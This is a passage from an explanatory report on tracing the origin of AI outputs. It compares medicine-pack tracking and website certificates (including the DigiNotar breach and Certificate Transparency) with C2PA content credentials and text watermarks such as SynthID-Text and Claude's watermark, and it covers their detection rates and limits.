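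It also requires every manufacturer, wholesaler and pharmacy to have compatible software, which has taken years longer than planned. In June 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended the deadline for small pharmacies from November 2024 to November 2026 and said other companies could ask for waivers, according to RAPS's *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules*. The other deadlines became May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers and November 2025 for large pharmacies, according to Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk*.

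In August 2026 the FDA again extended the exemption for small pharmacies, to 27 November 2027. The exemption applies automatically if the company that owns the pharmacy has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians, according to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) reports that the agency is using the time to survey small pharmacies, which often lack the money and systems to exchange data on each pack. Meanwhile, they can keep using their current methods, but the exemption covers only some of the law's requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*.

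Thirteen years after the law passed, the electronic trail can still stop at a small pharmacy, one step before the patient. Europe does its checking at that step.

### How a browser checks a website

Suppose the travel magazine that published the insulin paragraph sets up its website. It creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key on its server and sends the public key to a certificate authority such as DigiCert. The authority confirms that the magazine controls the domain name, then signs a certificate that links that name to the public key.

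When a reader opens the site, the server sends the certificate, and the browser follows a chain of signatures. The authority usually signs customers' certificates with an intermediate key, and uses its most closely guarded key, the root key, to sign a certificate for that intermediate key. The browser has a list of trusted root certificates, which Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) calls a root store. If the chain ends at a certificate on the list, the browser accepts the site's certificate. The server then has to prove, for this connection, that it holds the private key.

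The server gives its certificate to every visitor, but because of this last step, an impostor who presents a copy cannot complete the connection. Cars and medicine packs have no equivalent secret, so a forger who can read the label can reproduce it.

A website certificate shows that the browser has reached the domain in the address bar. It doesn't show that the site's owner is honest, since a swindler who owns a domain can get a valid certificate for it. The scheme also relies on every authority in the root store, because browsers accept certificates from a careless authority as readily as from any other.

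### The DigiNotar breach

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates in its name. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the report of an investigation into the breach for the Dutch government. The rogue certificates had genuine DigiNotar signatures, so they passed browsers' signature checks.

DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July, nine days after the first rogue certificate, and revoked the ones it knew about. By the end of the month it thought it had the problem under control. On 28 August the contents of another rogue certificate, for Google's domains, appeared in public, and nobody had revoked it. Attackers had already used it for weeks against about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran, probably to intercept traffic meant for Google.

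The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out more. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificates. Most of the logs were on the same servers, and someone had tampered with the logs, so the absence of suspicious entries did not prove that there were no other rogue certificates. Some rogue certificates might also have matched genuine ones in every respect that a browser checks.

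As a result, nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers, even those issued to honest customers. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, according to CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*. The company went bankrupt that September, as iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports. An AI company that signed its outputs would run a similar risk. If an intruder gained control of its signing key and logs, readers could no longer tell its real outputs from forgeries, perhaps even for outputs made before the break-in.

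### Why revocation is unreliable

A certificate authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, and in some circumstances must do so within 24 hours. But revocation protects people only if their browsers detect it. A browser can check a list of revoked certificates or request each certificate's status when opening a page.

Neither method works well enough, according to *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules. A page may load content from many domains, so a browser that checks certificates live may have to wait for dozens of answers, some of which never arrive. Live checks also raise privacy concerns. Authorities do not always revoke certificates on time, even when everyone knows which ones are bad. Authorities no longer have to support live checks, as DeBlasio (2026) mentions in *Change to Chrome's CT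 policy*.

The Forum decided to make certificates expire sooner because browsers enforce expiry dates reliably. The longest permitted lifetime was 398 days until March 2026, when it dropped to 200. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Under the 47-day limit, a stolen key will stop being useful within seven weeks, even if browsers never receive notice of the theft. The change means more work for certificate authorities' customers, but 25 authorities voted for it, five abstained and none opposed it.

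### Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar's rogue certificate for Google caused harm partly because Google could not see that it existed. Certificate Transparency, which the DigiNotar breach helped to inspire, makes certificates public. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends its details to public logs run by several organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which the authority puts in the certificate. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

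Chrome rejects publicly trusted certificates that lack timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days, and from three if it lasts longer. At least two organisations must run the logs, so no operator can vouch for a certificate alone.

The logs let people detect bad certificates after they are issued, but only if somebody checks. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. Millions of devices use a service at that address to look up websites. Fina had no permission, and said it had entered the wrong address during internal tests. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) drew attention to the certificates on a public mailing list on 3 September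 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

Cloudflare sells its customers alerts about this kind of mistake. It admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that its own alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, that it received too many notices to review by hand, and that it had not switched on alerts for all its domains. Its staff also misjudged two private warnings before the public one. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

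The discovery also involved some luck. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not, so Fina could have skipped the logs without that software's users noticing. Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required every authority in Chrome's root store to log a certificate before issuing it. This rule would not have applied to Fina, which was in Microsoft's root store but not in Chrome's, Apple's or Mozilla's.

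### Who makes the rules stick

Certificate authorities follow the rules because a few browser makers can put them out of business. Google decides at its "sole discretion" which authorities Chrome trusts. It requires a full audit every year and public reports of anything that goes wrong, and it can remove an authority that falls short. If it does, Chrome users see a full-page warning when they visit sites run by that authority's customers, and the customers soon switch to another authority.

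Google used this power in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom (Taiwan) and Netlock (Hungary). Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites repeated compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome stopped accepting certificates they issued after 31 July 2025, but older ones kept working until they expired. The public logs made this milder penalty possible, because their timestamps show which certificates existed before the cut-off. In 2011 nobody had such independent dates for DigiNotar's certificates, and those held by honest customers stopped working overnight.

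The authorities usually adapt before it comes to that. DigiCert used to let customers keep certificates out of the public logs, but withdrew the option on 1 June 2026 because of Chrome's new rule, according to its *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs*.

Strict enforcement also hurts sites that have done nothing wrong. SSLMate, a company that monitors certificates, reports that in March 2023 certificate authorities issued over 150,000 certificates with invalid timestamps, which Safari and Chrome rejected. In May 2022 Google caused errors on some sites by retiring several logs too early. Website owners tolerate these failures because they would otherwise lose visitors. Publishers of AI text have no comparable reason to tolerate a checker that wrongly blocks their work.

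### Where AI outputs differ

Copying is the first obstacle. Europe can catch a copied medicine code because each pack should reach only one patient, so a second scan means something is wrong. But a magazine wants thousands of people to read its insulin paragraph, and every copy is as genuine as the first, so there is never a sensible time to retire the paragraph's code.

The website method is also hard to apply to AI text. A server can prove that it holds a private key because it responds to the browser directly. When someone reads a copied paragraph, the AI company isn't part of the exchange and can't give that proof. A signature made in advance can still show who signed the text, as long as the signature stays with the text and the wording doesn't change. The method fits better when an AI agent contacts a bank, because the company running the agent could prove its identity during the connection.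 Providers could also sign the responses they send directly, much as email servers sign messages.

AI outputs also stay just as useful without their signed record, which anyone can remove by retyping the insulin paragraph, changing a few words or taking a screenshot. By contrast, a pharmacist should refuse to dispense a pack with a broken seal, and a car without a number is hard to register or sell.

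The volume of AI outputs is another problem for checking them this way. The European medicine system handles about 38 million transactions a day. If 100 million people each received five answers a day from one chatbot, it would produce 500 million outputs a day, about 13 times as many. At the medicine system's alert rate, checking each output once would set off 400,000 alerts a day.

A website certificate identifies a site's key instead of each page, so one certificate covers everything the site sends for months. An AI registry could similarly list the keys that companies use to sign their outputs. Even with several keys for each of the 1,245 services on China's list, it would have only thousands of entries. C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed origin records to files, already has a list of trusted signers.

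Short certificate lifetimes would be harder to apply to AI outputs. A website can replace its certificate automatically every few weeks, but a picture saved in 2026 may still be circulating in 2036, with nobody to renew its signature. A checker would then need to know whether the key was valid when the company signed the picture. Independent timestamps could help, as they did when Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock.

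The hardest difference to overcome is that AI has no compulsory checkpoint. A car has to pass through a registration office, a medicine through a pharmacy and a website through a browser, and each of these can refuse something that lacks an identifier. Chan and colleagues hope that similar pressure will spread identifiers among AI agents, which could work because a bank can turn away an agent that has none. It is much less likely to work for text, because people's own writing has no identifier either, and a browser that warned readers about unmarked text would do so on nearly the whole web.

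## How does C2PA tie a file to the tool that made it?

C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed record, called a manifest or Content Credential, to a file. The record lists the tools that created and edited the file and can show where they used AI. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a non-profit, maintains the standard, which covers common image, video, audio and document formats, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

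The C2PA technical specification (2026) also includes a way to embed a manifest in plain text, but OpenAI and Anthropic watermark text and use C2PA only for files.

### Making a manifest

Suppose the travel magazine wants a picture to go with its paragraph about insulin. The editor asks a hypothetical image generator, Heron Image 2.0, for an image of a cool bag on an aeroplane's tray table. Before the service returns the picture as a JPEG, its software builds a manifest.

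C2PA begins with assertions, which are individual statements about the file. According to C2PA's guidance for developers, every standard manifest needs at least one assertion about actions, showing whether the tool created the file or opened an existing one. Heron's software records its own name and version and that it created the picture at 14:30 on 15 March 2026. It also records the source type as "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which means that a trained model made the whole picture.

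Another assertion contains a hash of the picture, which C2PA calls a hard binding. The manifest will be stored inside the JPEG, so the hash leaves out the part of the file that holds it.

The software then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and signs the claim with the company's private key. This one signature protects all the assertions, because changing any assertion changes its hash.

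Finally, the software can get a timestamp by sending a hash to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that adds the time and signs the result. The company itself supplied the 14:30 in the first assertion, but the timestamp is independent evidence that the signed record existed by a certain time. After Heron's certificate expires, a checker can use the timestamp to confirm that the company signed while the certificate was valid.

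### Checking a manifest

A reader who doubts the picture can upload it to a checking tool. The tool recalculates the hashes and tests the signature with the company's public key. It then follows the company's certificate to an authority on C2PA's trust list, much as a browser does for a website. Any change made after signing causes a hash or signature mismatch.

| What someone changes | What the checker finds |
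|---|---|
| One pixel of the picture | The picture doesn't match its hash |
| The AI label in an assertion | The assertion doesn't match its hash in the claim |
| The AI label and its hash in the claim | The claim doesn't match the signature |
| Nothing, but the manifest is missing | There is nothing to check |

C2PA calls a picture "valid" if the picture and its manifest are intact, and "trusted" if the signer is also on the trust list. The difference matters because anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a manifest with them.

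As with any digital signature, even a trusted result shows only that a key holder made these statements about this file, not that they are true. If a wrong setting made Heron's software write "2.0" while version 2.1 was running, all the hashes and signatures would still match. Google Cloud warns its customers of this and leaves them to decide whether a file's source is trustworthy.

A manifest can also contain statements that the signer collected from elsewhere. *Writing assertions and actions*, by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, separates these "gathered" assertions from "created" ones, which count as the signer's own statements. The hash of the content is always a created assertion. A careful reader would therefore want to know whether a model name was gathered or created.

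### Editing the picture in a second tool

The editor opens the picture in Plover, a hypothetical photo program from another company. She uses its AI eraser to remove a stray boarding pass, then crops the edges by hand.

Plover keeps Heron's manifest and adds a second one. The new manifest starts with an "opened" action that refers to the original picture as its parent, as set out in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026). The reference includes hashes, so nobody can later swap in a different history. Plover then lists the AI erasure and the crop, with separate codes for AI and human edits. Finally, it adds a hash of the new picture and signs everything with its own key.

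Plover can also record where it used AI. In one of C2PA's examples, a program marks a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, where AI removed a tree from the background. Similar entries can mark seconds 32.5 to 47 of a video or the third to fifth paragraphs of a section in a PDF. Some programs don't work with clearly defined areas, so C2PA lets them leave out the location.

A reader who checks the edited picture will see both companies, but the evidence for each is different. The checking software can compare the picture with Plover's hash but not with Heron's, because the original pixels are gone. It can confirm that Heron's manifest is intact and that Plover named it as the parent, but the reader has to trust that Plover opened the right picture and checked it properly. If the picture went through five more programs, its link to Heron would depend on all of them.

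Sometimes the earlier tool leaves no manifest. If the editor pasted in a sky from a generator that doesn't use C2PA, Plover could still label the sky as AI-generated, provided it had that information. But the label would be Plover's statement alone, with no signature from the generator.

A photo program that doesn't support C2PA might drop Heron's manifest, or leave it in the file after changing the picture. If the manifest stays, its hash no longer matches and the check fails. Google Cloud warns that any edit in such a tool counts as tampering, so a failed check shows that the file has changed, but not whether the change was a harmless crop or a deliberate forgery.

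### What a manifest can record about the AI

C2PA has several places for information about an AI source, and they correspond to different levels of attribution.

| Information | Needed for a new AI picture? | Example | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Yes | The company behind Heron | Usually the provider |
| Type of source | Yes | Made entirely by a trained model | Some AI |
| Software | Yes | Heron Image 2.0 | The AI system |
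| Model type | Only if the tool adds an AI disclosure | Diffusion model | A broad class of models |
| Model name | No | Heron Diffusion v4 | The model version, if the name includes it |
| Model identifier | No | A web address for that model | The model version, if the address is specific enough |

The software's version number is easy to mistake for the model's. Heron Image 2.0 might be a release of the program that users see, and the company could replace the model behind it without changing the number.

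The last three rows belong to an "AI disclosure" assertion, which is not in version 2.3 of the specification (January 2026) but which C2PA's July paper describes as part of version 2.4. A tool that adds the disclosure must give the model type, but C2PA only encourages it to fill in the rest. Code published by Google (2026) follows the same rules and offers three descriptions of human involvement: "fully_autonomous", "prompt_guided" and "human_validated".

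If a registry gave each version of an AI model a number, a tool could put that number in the identifier field, and a reader could go straight from a picture to the model's entry.

Manifests can also record the prompt, any reference images and the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for generation. Someone with access to the same model and settings could use these to try to reproduce the image. C2PA advises caution because prompts can contain personal information.

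### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic record

In practice, the large AI companies' credentials identify the company more reliably than the model version.

OpenAI gives the most detail of the three. A sample result in its developer guide, *Content provenance*, shows the issuer as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model as "gpt-image" and the time of generation to the second. But "gpt-image" has no version number, so it identifies a family of models, which has included gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. The guide also says that the checker shows the model only when that information is available.

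In 2024, OpenAI's early C2PA credentials listed DALL-E 3 as the model for pictures requested through its API, and also listed ChatGPT for pictures made there, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI equips DALL-E 3 with C2PA metadata*. Readers could therefore tell whether a picture came from ChatGPT or the API, even though both used the same model.

Google signs every picture that its Gemini 3 Pro Image model, also known as Nano Banana Pro, creates or modifies on Google Cloud, with "Google LLC" as the signer. Google announced in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that the model also adds C2PA metadata in the Gemini app and Google Ads. The signer's name alone does not distinguish this model from Google's others. A reader also needs the type of source to tell whether a picture came from AI, because Google's involvement does not show this: the company also provides signing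 certificates for photographs taken on its Pixel phones.

Anthropic describes its credential as a signal that Claude processed a file. According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, a match in its public checker means that Claude may have made or processed the file. Anthropic lists at least 18 models that support these credentials, from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.2, so the name "Claude" alone does not identify the model. Some cloud services lack the credential because they don't offer the Claude file features it comes with.

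"Processed" is weaker than "made", since Claude might only have converted a photograph to another format. OpenAI likewise warns that its signals do not show how much of a file its tools generated or edited.

To find the exact version of gpt-image, an investigator could check the time in the manifest against a registry of dated versions, if one existed, or ask OpenAI.

### Who gets onto the trust list

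A company needs a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list to sign manifests that checkers treat as trusted. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that the list contains certificate authorities rather than individual products. A second list covers time-stamping authorities.

C2PA created the official list in its January 2024 specification, but until the conformance programme began, checkers used an unofficial one that C2PA maintained internally, according to C2PA (2025). The programme, which opened on 4 June 2025, assesses products that create manifests, products that check them, and certificate authorities.

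Applicants to the conformance programme sign a legal agreement and send diagrams and documents about their product, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. A company that makes manifests must also describe how it creates and stores its keys and how it prevents errors, misuse and attacks. Programme staff follow up with questions. If they accept the product, it joins a public list and can get a signing certificate.

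The strength of this assessment as proof depends on how closely anyone examines the product. In its guidance, C2PA calls a place on the list an "independent signal" that the product follows the standard. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), notes from a digital identity group's meeting shortly before the program launched, reports that applicants in the first phase would assert their own compliance because audits were too complex to arrange quickly. For products admitted in that phase, the listing is better evidence that a company made binding promises than that an outsider tested the product.

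By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA warned buyers of a queue. Five days later, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it had joined the list of conforming products. The programme is still small, given that it also covers cameras, editing software and checking tools. Companies outside it can use C2PA and declare that they follow the specification, but other companies' tools may not recognise their manifests.

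Each certificate shows one of two assurance levels, which indicate how confident a reader can be that the product's signatures reflect what it was designed to do. C2PA sets a maximum level for each product, but a particular copy may get a lower one.

Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Before issuing a certificate, Google checks that the request comes from a registered app on a genuine phone with approved software, and checks how recently the phone received security updates. The phone keeps the signing key in a protected part of its hardware. These measures make it harder to steal or misuse a key, but they would not correct a wrong model name that an AI company's own software had entered.

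### How a signer loses trust

A certificate authority can revoke a product's certificate, and C2PA's specification includes a check for revocation when a tool validates a manifest. The trust list contains only authorities, so C2PA could not use it to exclude one problematic product. It would have to remove the authority that issued the product's certificate, which would also affect that authority's other customers.

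Trusted timestamps can help older files stay valid after a certificate is revoked. If Heron's company lost control of its key in June and the authority revoked the certificate, a picture with a trusted timestamp from March could remain valid. Without the timestamp, it would be harder to show that the picture was signed before the key was lost, because a thief could write any date into the manifest.

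On 1 January 2026, C2PA froze its interim trust list, so no new signers can join and existing certificates will expire. C2PA says files signed while those certificates were valid will still pass under the older rules, but it encourages checking tools to show them separately from files made by conforming products. Two genuine pictures from the same company may therefore get different labels, depending on when the company signed them.

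### How files lose their manifests

Uploading a file, changing its format, resizing it or taking a screenshot can remove or break its manifest, according to OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor C2PA reports how often manifests survive on any major platform, so it is hard to say what share of AI pictures still have a manifest when people see them.

This is difficult to fix. For example, when the magazine posts its picture on a social network, the network may make a smaller copy for phones. If the network's software doesn't copy the manifest, the record is lost. If it copies the manifest unchanged, the check fails because the smaller picture has a different hash. To keep the history intact, the network has to sign a new manifest that records the resizing, as Plover did for its edits. A platform that wants to preserve credentials therefore needs its own signing key and certificate.

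C2PA's guidance mentions LinkedIn and YouTube as platforms that display credentials, but a platform can display them on some files and lose them on others. Losses also add up as people share a file across services. If each of three services preserved credentials on 80% of files, only about 51% of files would still have them after passing through all three.

AI services can lose manifests too. The OpenAI forum post *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?* describes a picture that passed OpenAI's public check. After the user uploaded the same file to ChatGPT, the copy in the chat seemed to contain only the basic parts of a PNG image, without the credentials. This is one person's report, and it relies partly on ChatGPT's description of the file. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's systems read the manifest before removing it.

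If they hadn't, a picture edited in ChatGPT would get a new manifest with no link to the first. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is meant to prevent this. According to IPTC's summary, AI providers agree to keep existing marks on files users give their systems, where technically feasible. Under the Code, providers should also forbid users from deliberately removing the marks.

### Recovering a lost manifest

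A company can prepare for the loss of a file's manifest by storing a copy in a searchable database. C2PA calls a recoverable record of this kind a Durable Content Credential. To find the copy, a checker needs either a watermark in the picture or a content fingerprint.

A watermark holds too little data for a whole manifest, but enough for a short code that points to one. If a reader takes a screenshot of the magazine's picture, the screenshot has no manifest. But if the watermark is still readable, a checker can extract the code and look up the manifest in the database.

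A content fingerprint identifies a picture without adding anything to it. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 squares and records whether each square is brighter or darker than average, which gives a string of 64 ones and zeros. The company stores this string with the manifest. To identify a screenshot of the picture, the checker calculates the screenshot's string and looks for the closest stored match. The screenshot's string might differ from the original's in 3 of the 64 places, while an unrelated picture's might differ in about 30.

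The database's operator has to decide how close a match must be. A strict limit misses copies that someone has cropped or recoloured, while a loose one can return the wrong manifest when two photographs show similar aeroplane cabins. C2PA describes such matching as probabilistic, and notes that people can sometimes remove or fake watermarks.

A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than one still attached to its file. Its signature still shows what Heron's company stated about the original picture, but the screenshot will not match the manifest's hash. The reader has to rely on the watermark or content fingerprint to link the screenshot to the manifest, and should compare the screenshot with the original if the database has a copy.

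These methods also need someone to run the database for as long as the pictures circulate, and checkers need to know which database to search. A watermark that identifies only a company avoids both problems but provides less information. OpenAI puts a watermark in its pictures alongside the manifest, so that some sign of their origin remains if the manifest is lost. Its developer guide shows a sample result for a detected watermark, with the fields for the model and the time of generation left empty.

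## How does a watermark show which company's model was used?

A text watermark points to a company because the company's secret key influences which words its model picks. Someone who holds the key can check whether the words in a passage fit it more often than they would by chance. Google has marked text from its Gemini models this way since 2024, using a method called SynthID-Text, and Anthropic began marking text from Claude with a version of the same method in August 2026. Pictures, video and sound carry a different kind of watermark, which can also hold a short message.

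### Choosing the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose Claude has written "Keep your insulin in your" and the next word will describe the traveller's luggage. The model gives "hand" a probability of 50%, "cabin" 30% and "carry-on" 20%. Any of the three would suit the reader, so the software normally uses a random number to choose between them.

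In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed calculating the random numbers from a secret key and the preceding words. Anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers later, though they look random to everyone else. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi could study the moves afterwards and work out where they came from.

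In Aaronson's scheme, each candidate word gets a number r between 0 and 1. If the model gave the word a probability of p, the software calculates r^(1/p) and picks the word with the highest result. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for "hand", 0.3 for "cabin" and 0.2 for "carry-on", and the values of r are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. The results are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.03, so the software picks "cabin". Over many such choices, "hand" is still picked half the time, which matches its probability. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, and a detector with the key can measure this.

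*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) recounts that OpenAI built a text watermark but explained in 2024 why it had not released it. One of its concerns was that even a low rate of false alarms would wrongly flag a great deal of text. Google released a text watermark the same year.

### A tournament between words

SynthID-Text replaces Aaronson's formula with a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind describe it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature*. The software combines the key with the previous four tokens to give every candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. A two-round version might produce these scores for the insulin sentence:

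| Candidate | First-round score | Second-round score |
|---|---|---|
| hand | 1 | 0 |
| cabin | 0 | 1 |
| carry-on | 1 | 1 |

The software draws four words according to the model's probabilities, and it can draw the same word more than once. Suppose it draws "hand", "cabin", "hand" and "carry-on". In the first match, "hand" beats "cabin" by 1 to 0. In the second, "hand" and "carry-on" both score 1, so the software picks one at random, and "carry-on" advances. In the final, "carry-on" beats "hand" by 1 to 0, so the model writes "carry-on".

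The least likely of the three words won this time, but the scores would be different if the preceding four words were different. As long as each match has exactly two entrants, a word's chance of winning, averaged over all the scores it might get, equals the probability the model gave it. Matches with more entrants make the watermark stronger, but they change the words' average chances of winning and somewhat reduce the quality of the text.

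If the model had been almost certain of "hand", all four entrants would probably have been "hand". The word would then have won whatever its scores, and the result would have given no evidence of the key. A watermark therefore depends on how uncertain the model is about the next word, which researchers measure as entropy.

Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. A full tournament of that size would need more than a billion entrants for every token, but the software can calculate the final probabilities without drawing them all. In a test on Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the 30 rounds slowed generation by only 0.57%.

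### Adding up the evidence

To check a passage, a detector recalculates the scores of its words and averages them. In a simplified version with one round, each word scores either 0 or 1. If someone wrote the passage without the key, both scores are equally likely, so the average should be close to 0.5.

Suppose a watermarked model has two equally likely words at every step and draws two entrants. Half the time it draws the same word twice, and that word's score averages 0.5. The rest of the time it draws both words and picks the one with the higher score. Each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the higher of the two averages 0.75. The overall average is therefore 0.625.

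Unmarked text can also reach 0.62 by chance, but this is less likely in longer text. The average's standard deviation, or typical distance from 0.5, is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of words. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival watermark, uses the same kind of calculation to test SynthID-Text.

| Length | Standard deviation | An average of 0.62 lies above chance by | Unmarked texts that score as high |
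|---|---|---|---|
| 80 words | 0.056 | 2.1 standard deviations | About 1 in 60 |
| 200 words | 0.035 | 3.4 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 400 words | 0.025 | 4.8 | About 1 in 1.3 million |

An 80-word paragraph about insulin would therefore give only weak evidence, even if the model had equally likely words to choose from at every step. Real text offers fewer such choices. If a dry, factual article had an average score of 0.53, it would need about 3,200 words to reach the same 3.4 standard deviations. The real detector does better because it scores each word in every round, although later rounds add less and less.

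### How often detectors find the mark

Dathathri and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on three small open models, using questions that needed answers several sentences long. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of answers written by people. For answers of equal length, it detected a larger share of the watermarked ones than a detector for Aaronson's method did, and the advantage was greatest when the model had less choice of words. They also let the detector give no verdict on uncertain texts, to keep its error rate low on the rest. Google's released detector accordingly has three possible results: watermarked, unwatermarked and uncertain.

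Outside tests of the open-source version have found much lower detection rates than you might expect from the worked example. Nemecek and colleagues tested two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and also allowed 1% false alarms. They detected 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a detection rate of 20%, with 80% of results uncertain and a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. One of the false alarms was a standard typing-test sentence.

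These figures don't show how well Google or Anthropic can detect their own text. Nemecek and colleagues used the plain average, while Dathathri and colleagues mostly used a detector trained on examples of marked and unmarked text, which performs better. But *TextSeal* rejects trained detectors for evidence that may have legal weight, because they have no guaranteed limit on false alarms. A publisher sorting thousands of submissions might reasonably prefer the more sensitive trained detector, but a detector with a known error rate would better protect a student accused of cheating.

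*Watermarking* (2026) points out that even a well-measured average error rate doesn't guarantee that the next result is reliable. It proposes calibrating detectors on separate sets of marked and unmarked text, with one error limit for false attributions and another for missed ones. An auditor could then require a stricter limit for the error that does more harm.

Editing lowers detection rates further. In the forensic study, paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts that the SynthID detector had recognised. Earlier research reviewed by Nemecek and colleagues found that marks mostly survive light edits but do not survive translation. The same research found that marks survive mixing with human writing if enough marked words remain.

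### What Claude's watermark covers

Anthropic lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. At least 18 of them also watermark text that customers get through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. The travel magazine's paragraph came from Opus 5.5 on AWS, so it would have the watermark.

For six of the older models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how much the model varies its word choices, so a long article from one of these models could test negative even if nobody had edited it.

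The mark applies only to words that Claude chooses. If Claude corrects the commas in an editor's own article, there may be too few changes to detect the mark. If it translates the article, it chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the mark even though the ideas are the editor's. Code usually has a weaker mark than prose because more of it has to be exact, although comments leave more freedom.

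Facts cause the same difficulty because they leave a model little choice of words. Anthropic's example is the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can follow "Principia". Claude would also have little choice in stating the storage temperature in the insulin paragraph, so the watermark would be mostly in the surrounding words. A detector might show that Claude had helped with the paragraph, but not whether Claude or the editor had supplied a wrong temperature.

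According to Anthropic, its key can be used only to estimate the likelihood that a text was "partly written by Claude". A positive result does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. The detector also can't recognise text from another company's model, even if that company uses SynthID-Text too, because it would have a different key.

Few people can check even this. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to eligible regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some companies that must check their own Claude output can also use it. Stellman (2026) noted in November, in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, that most people still had no way to test a text. The magazine could apply as a news organisation, but its reader with diabetes probably couldn't.

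Companies have a reason to restrict access to detectors, since unlimited testing could help someone remove or imitate the mark. But restricted access also makes a result harder to dispute. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Anthropic will calibrate the detector, decide who can use it and settle disagreements about its results, so someone wrongly flagged would have to rely on the company whose tool made the mistake.

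Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, questioned this. He argued that Anthropic could in principle switch the mark on only for European users, since it is added as the model writes and needs no retraining. A reader replied that Anthropic cannot know where a text will end up. That is also a strong argument for using the mark worldwide to support attribution, because if it depended on the user's location, some of the model's text would be unmarked and readers could not tell.

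### Does the watermark make the writing worse?

Thousands of people discussed Anthropic's plan online within days of its announcement. Their most prominent complaint was that a watermark would inevitably damage code. The business press reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions.

Results from an older kind of watermark partly support this complaint. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed using the key to divide the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list" at each step, then changing the model's odds to make the green words more likely. A later study found that marking every token of code this way made more programs fail their tests. Marking only the places where several tokens were plausible prevented most of the added failures. The two-entrant version of SynthID-Text doesn't change the average odds, so these results don't apply to it directly.

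Google tested SynthID-Text by sending a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then comparing users' ratings of about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

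Anthropic cites both results and adds that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. But thumbs-up ratings are a crude way to find subtle errors in code, and both companies were assessing their own products.

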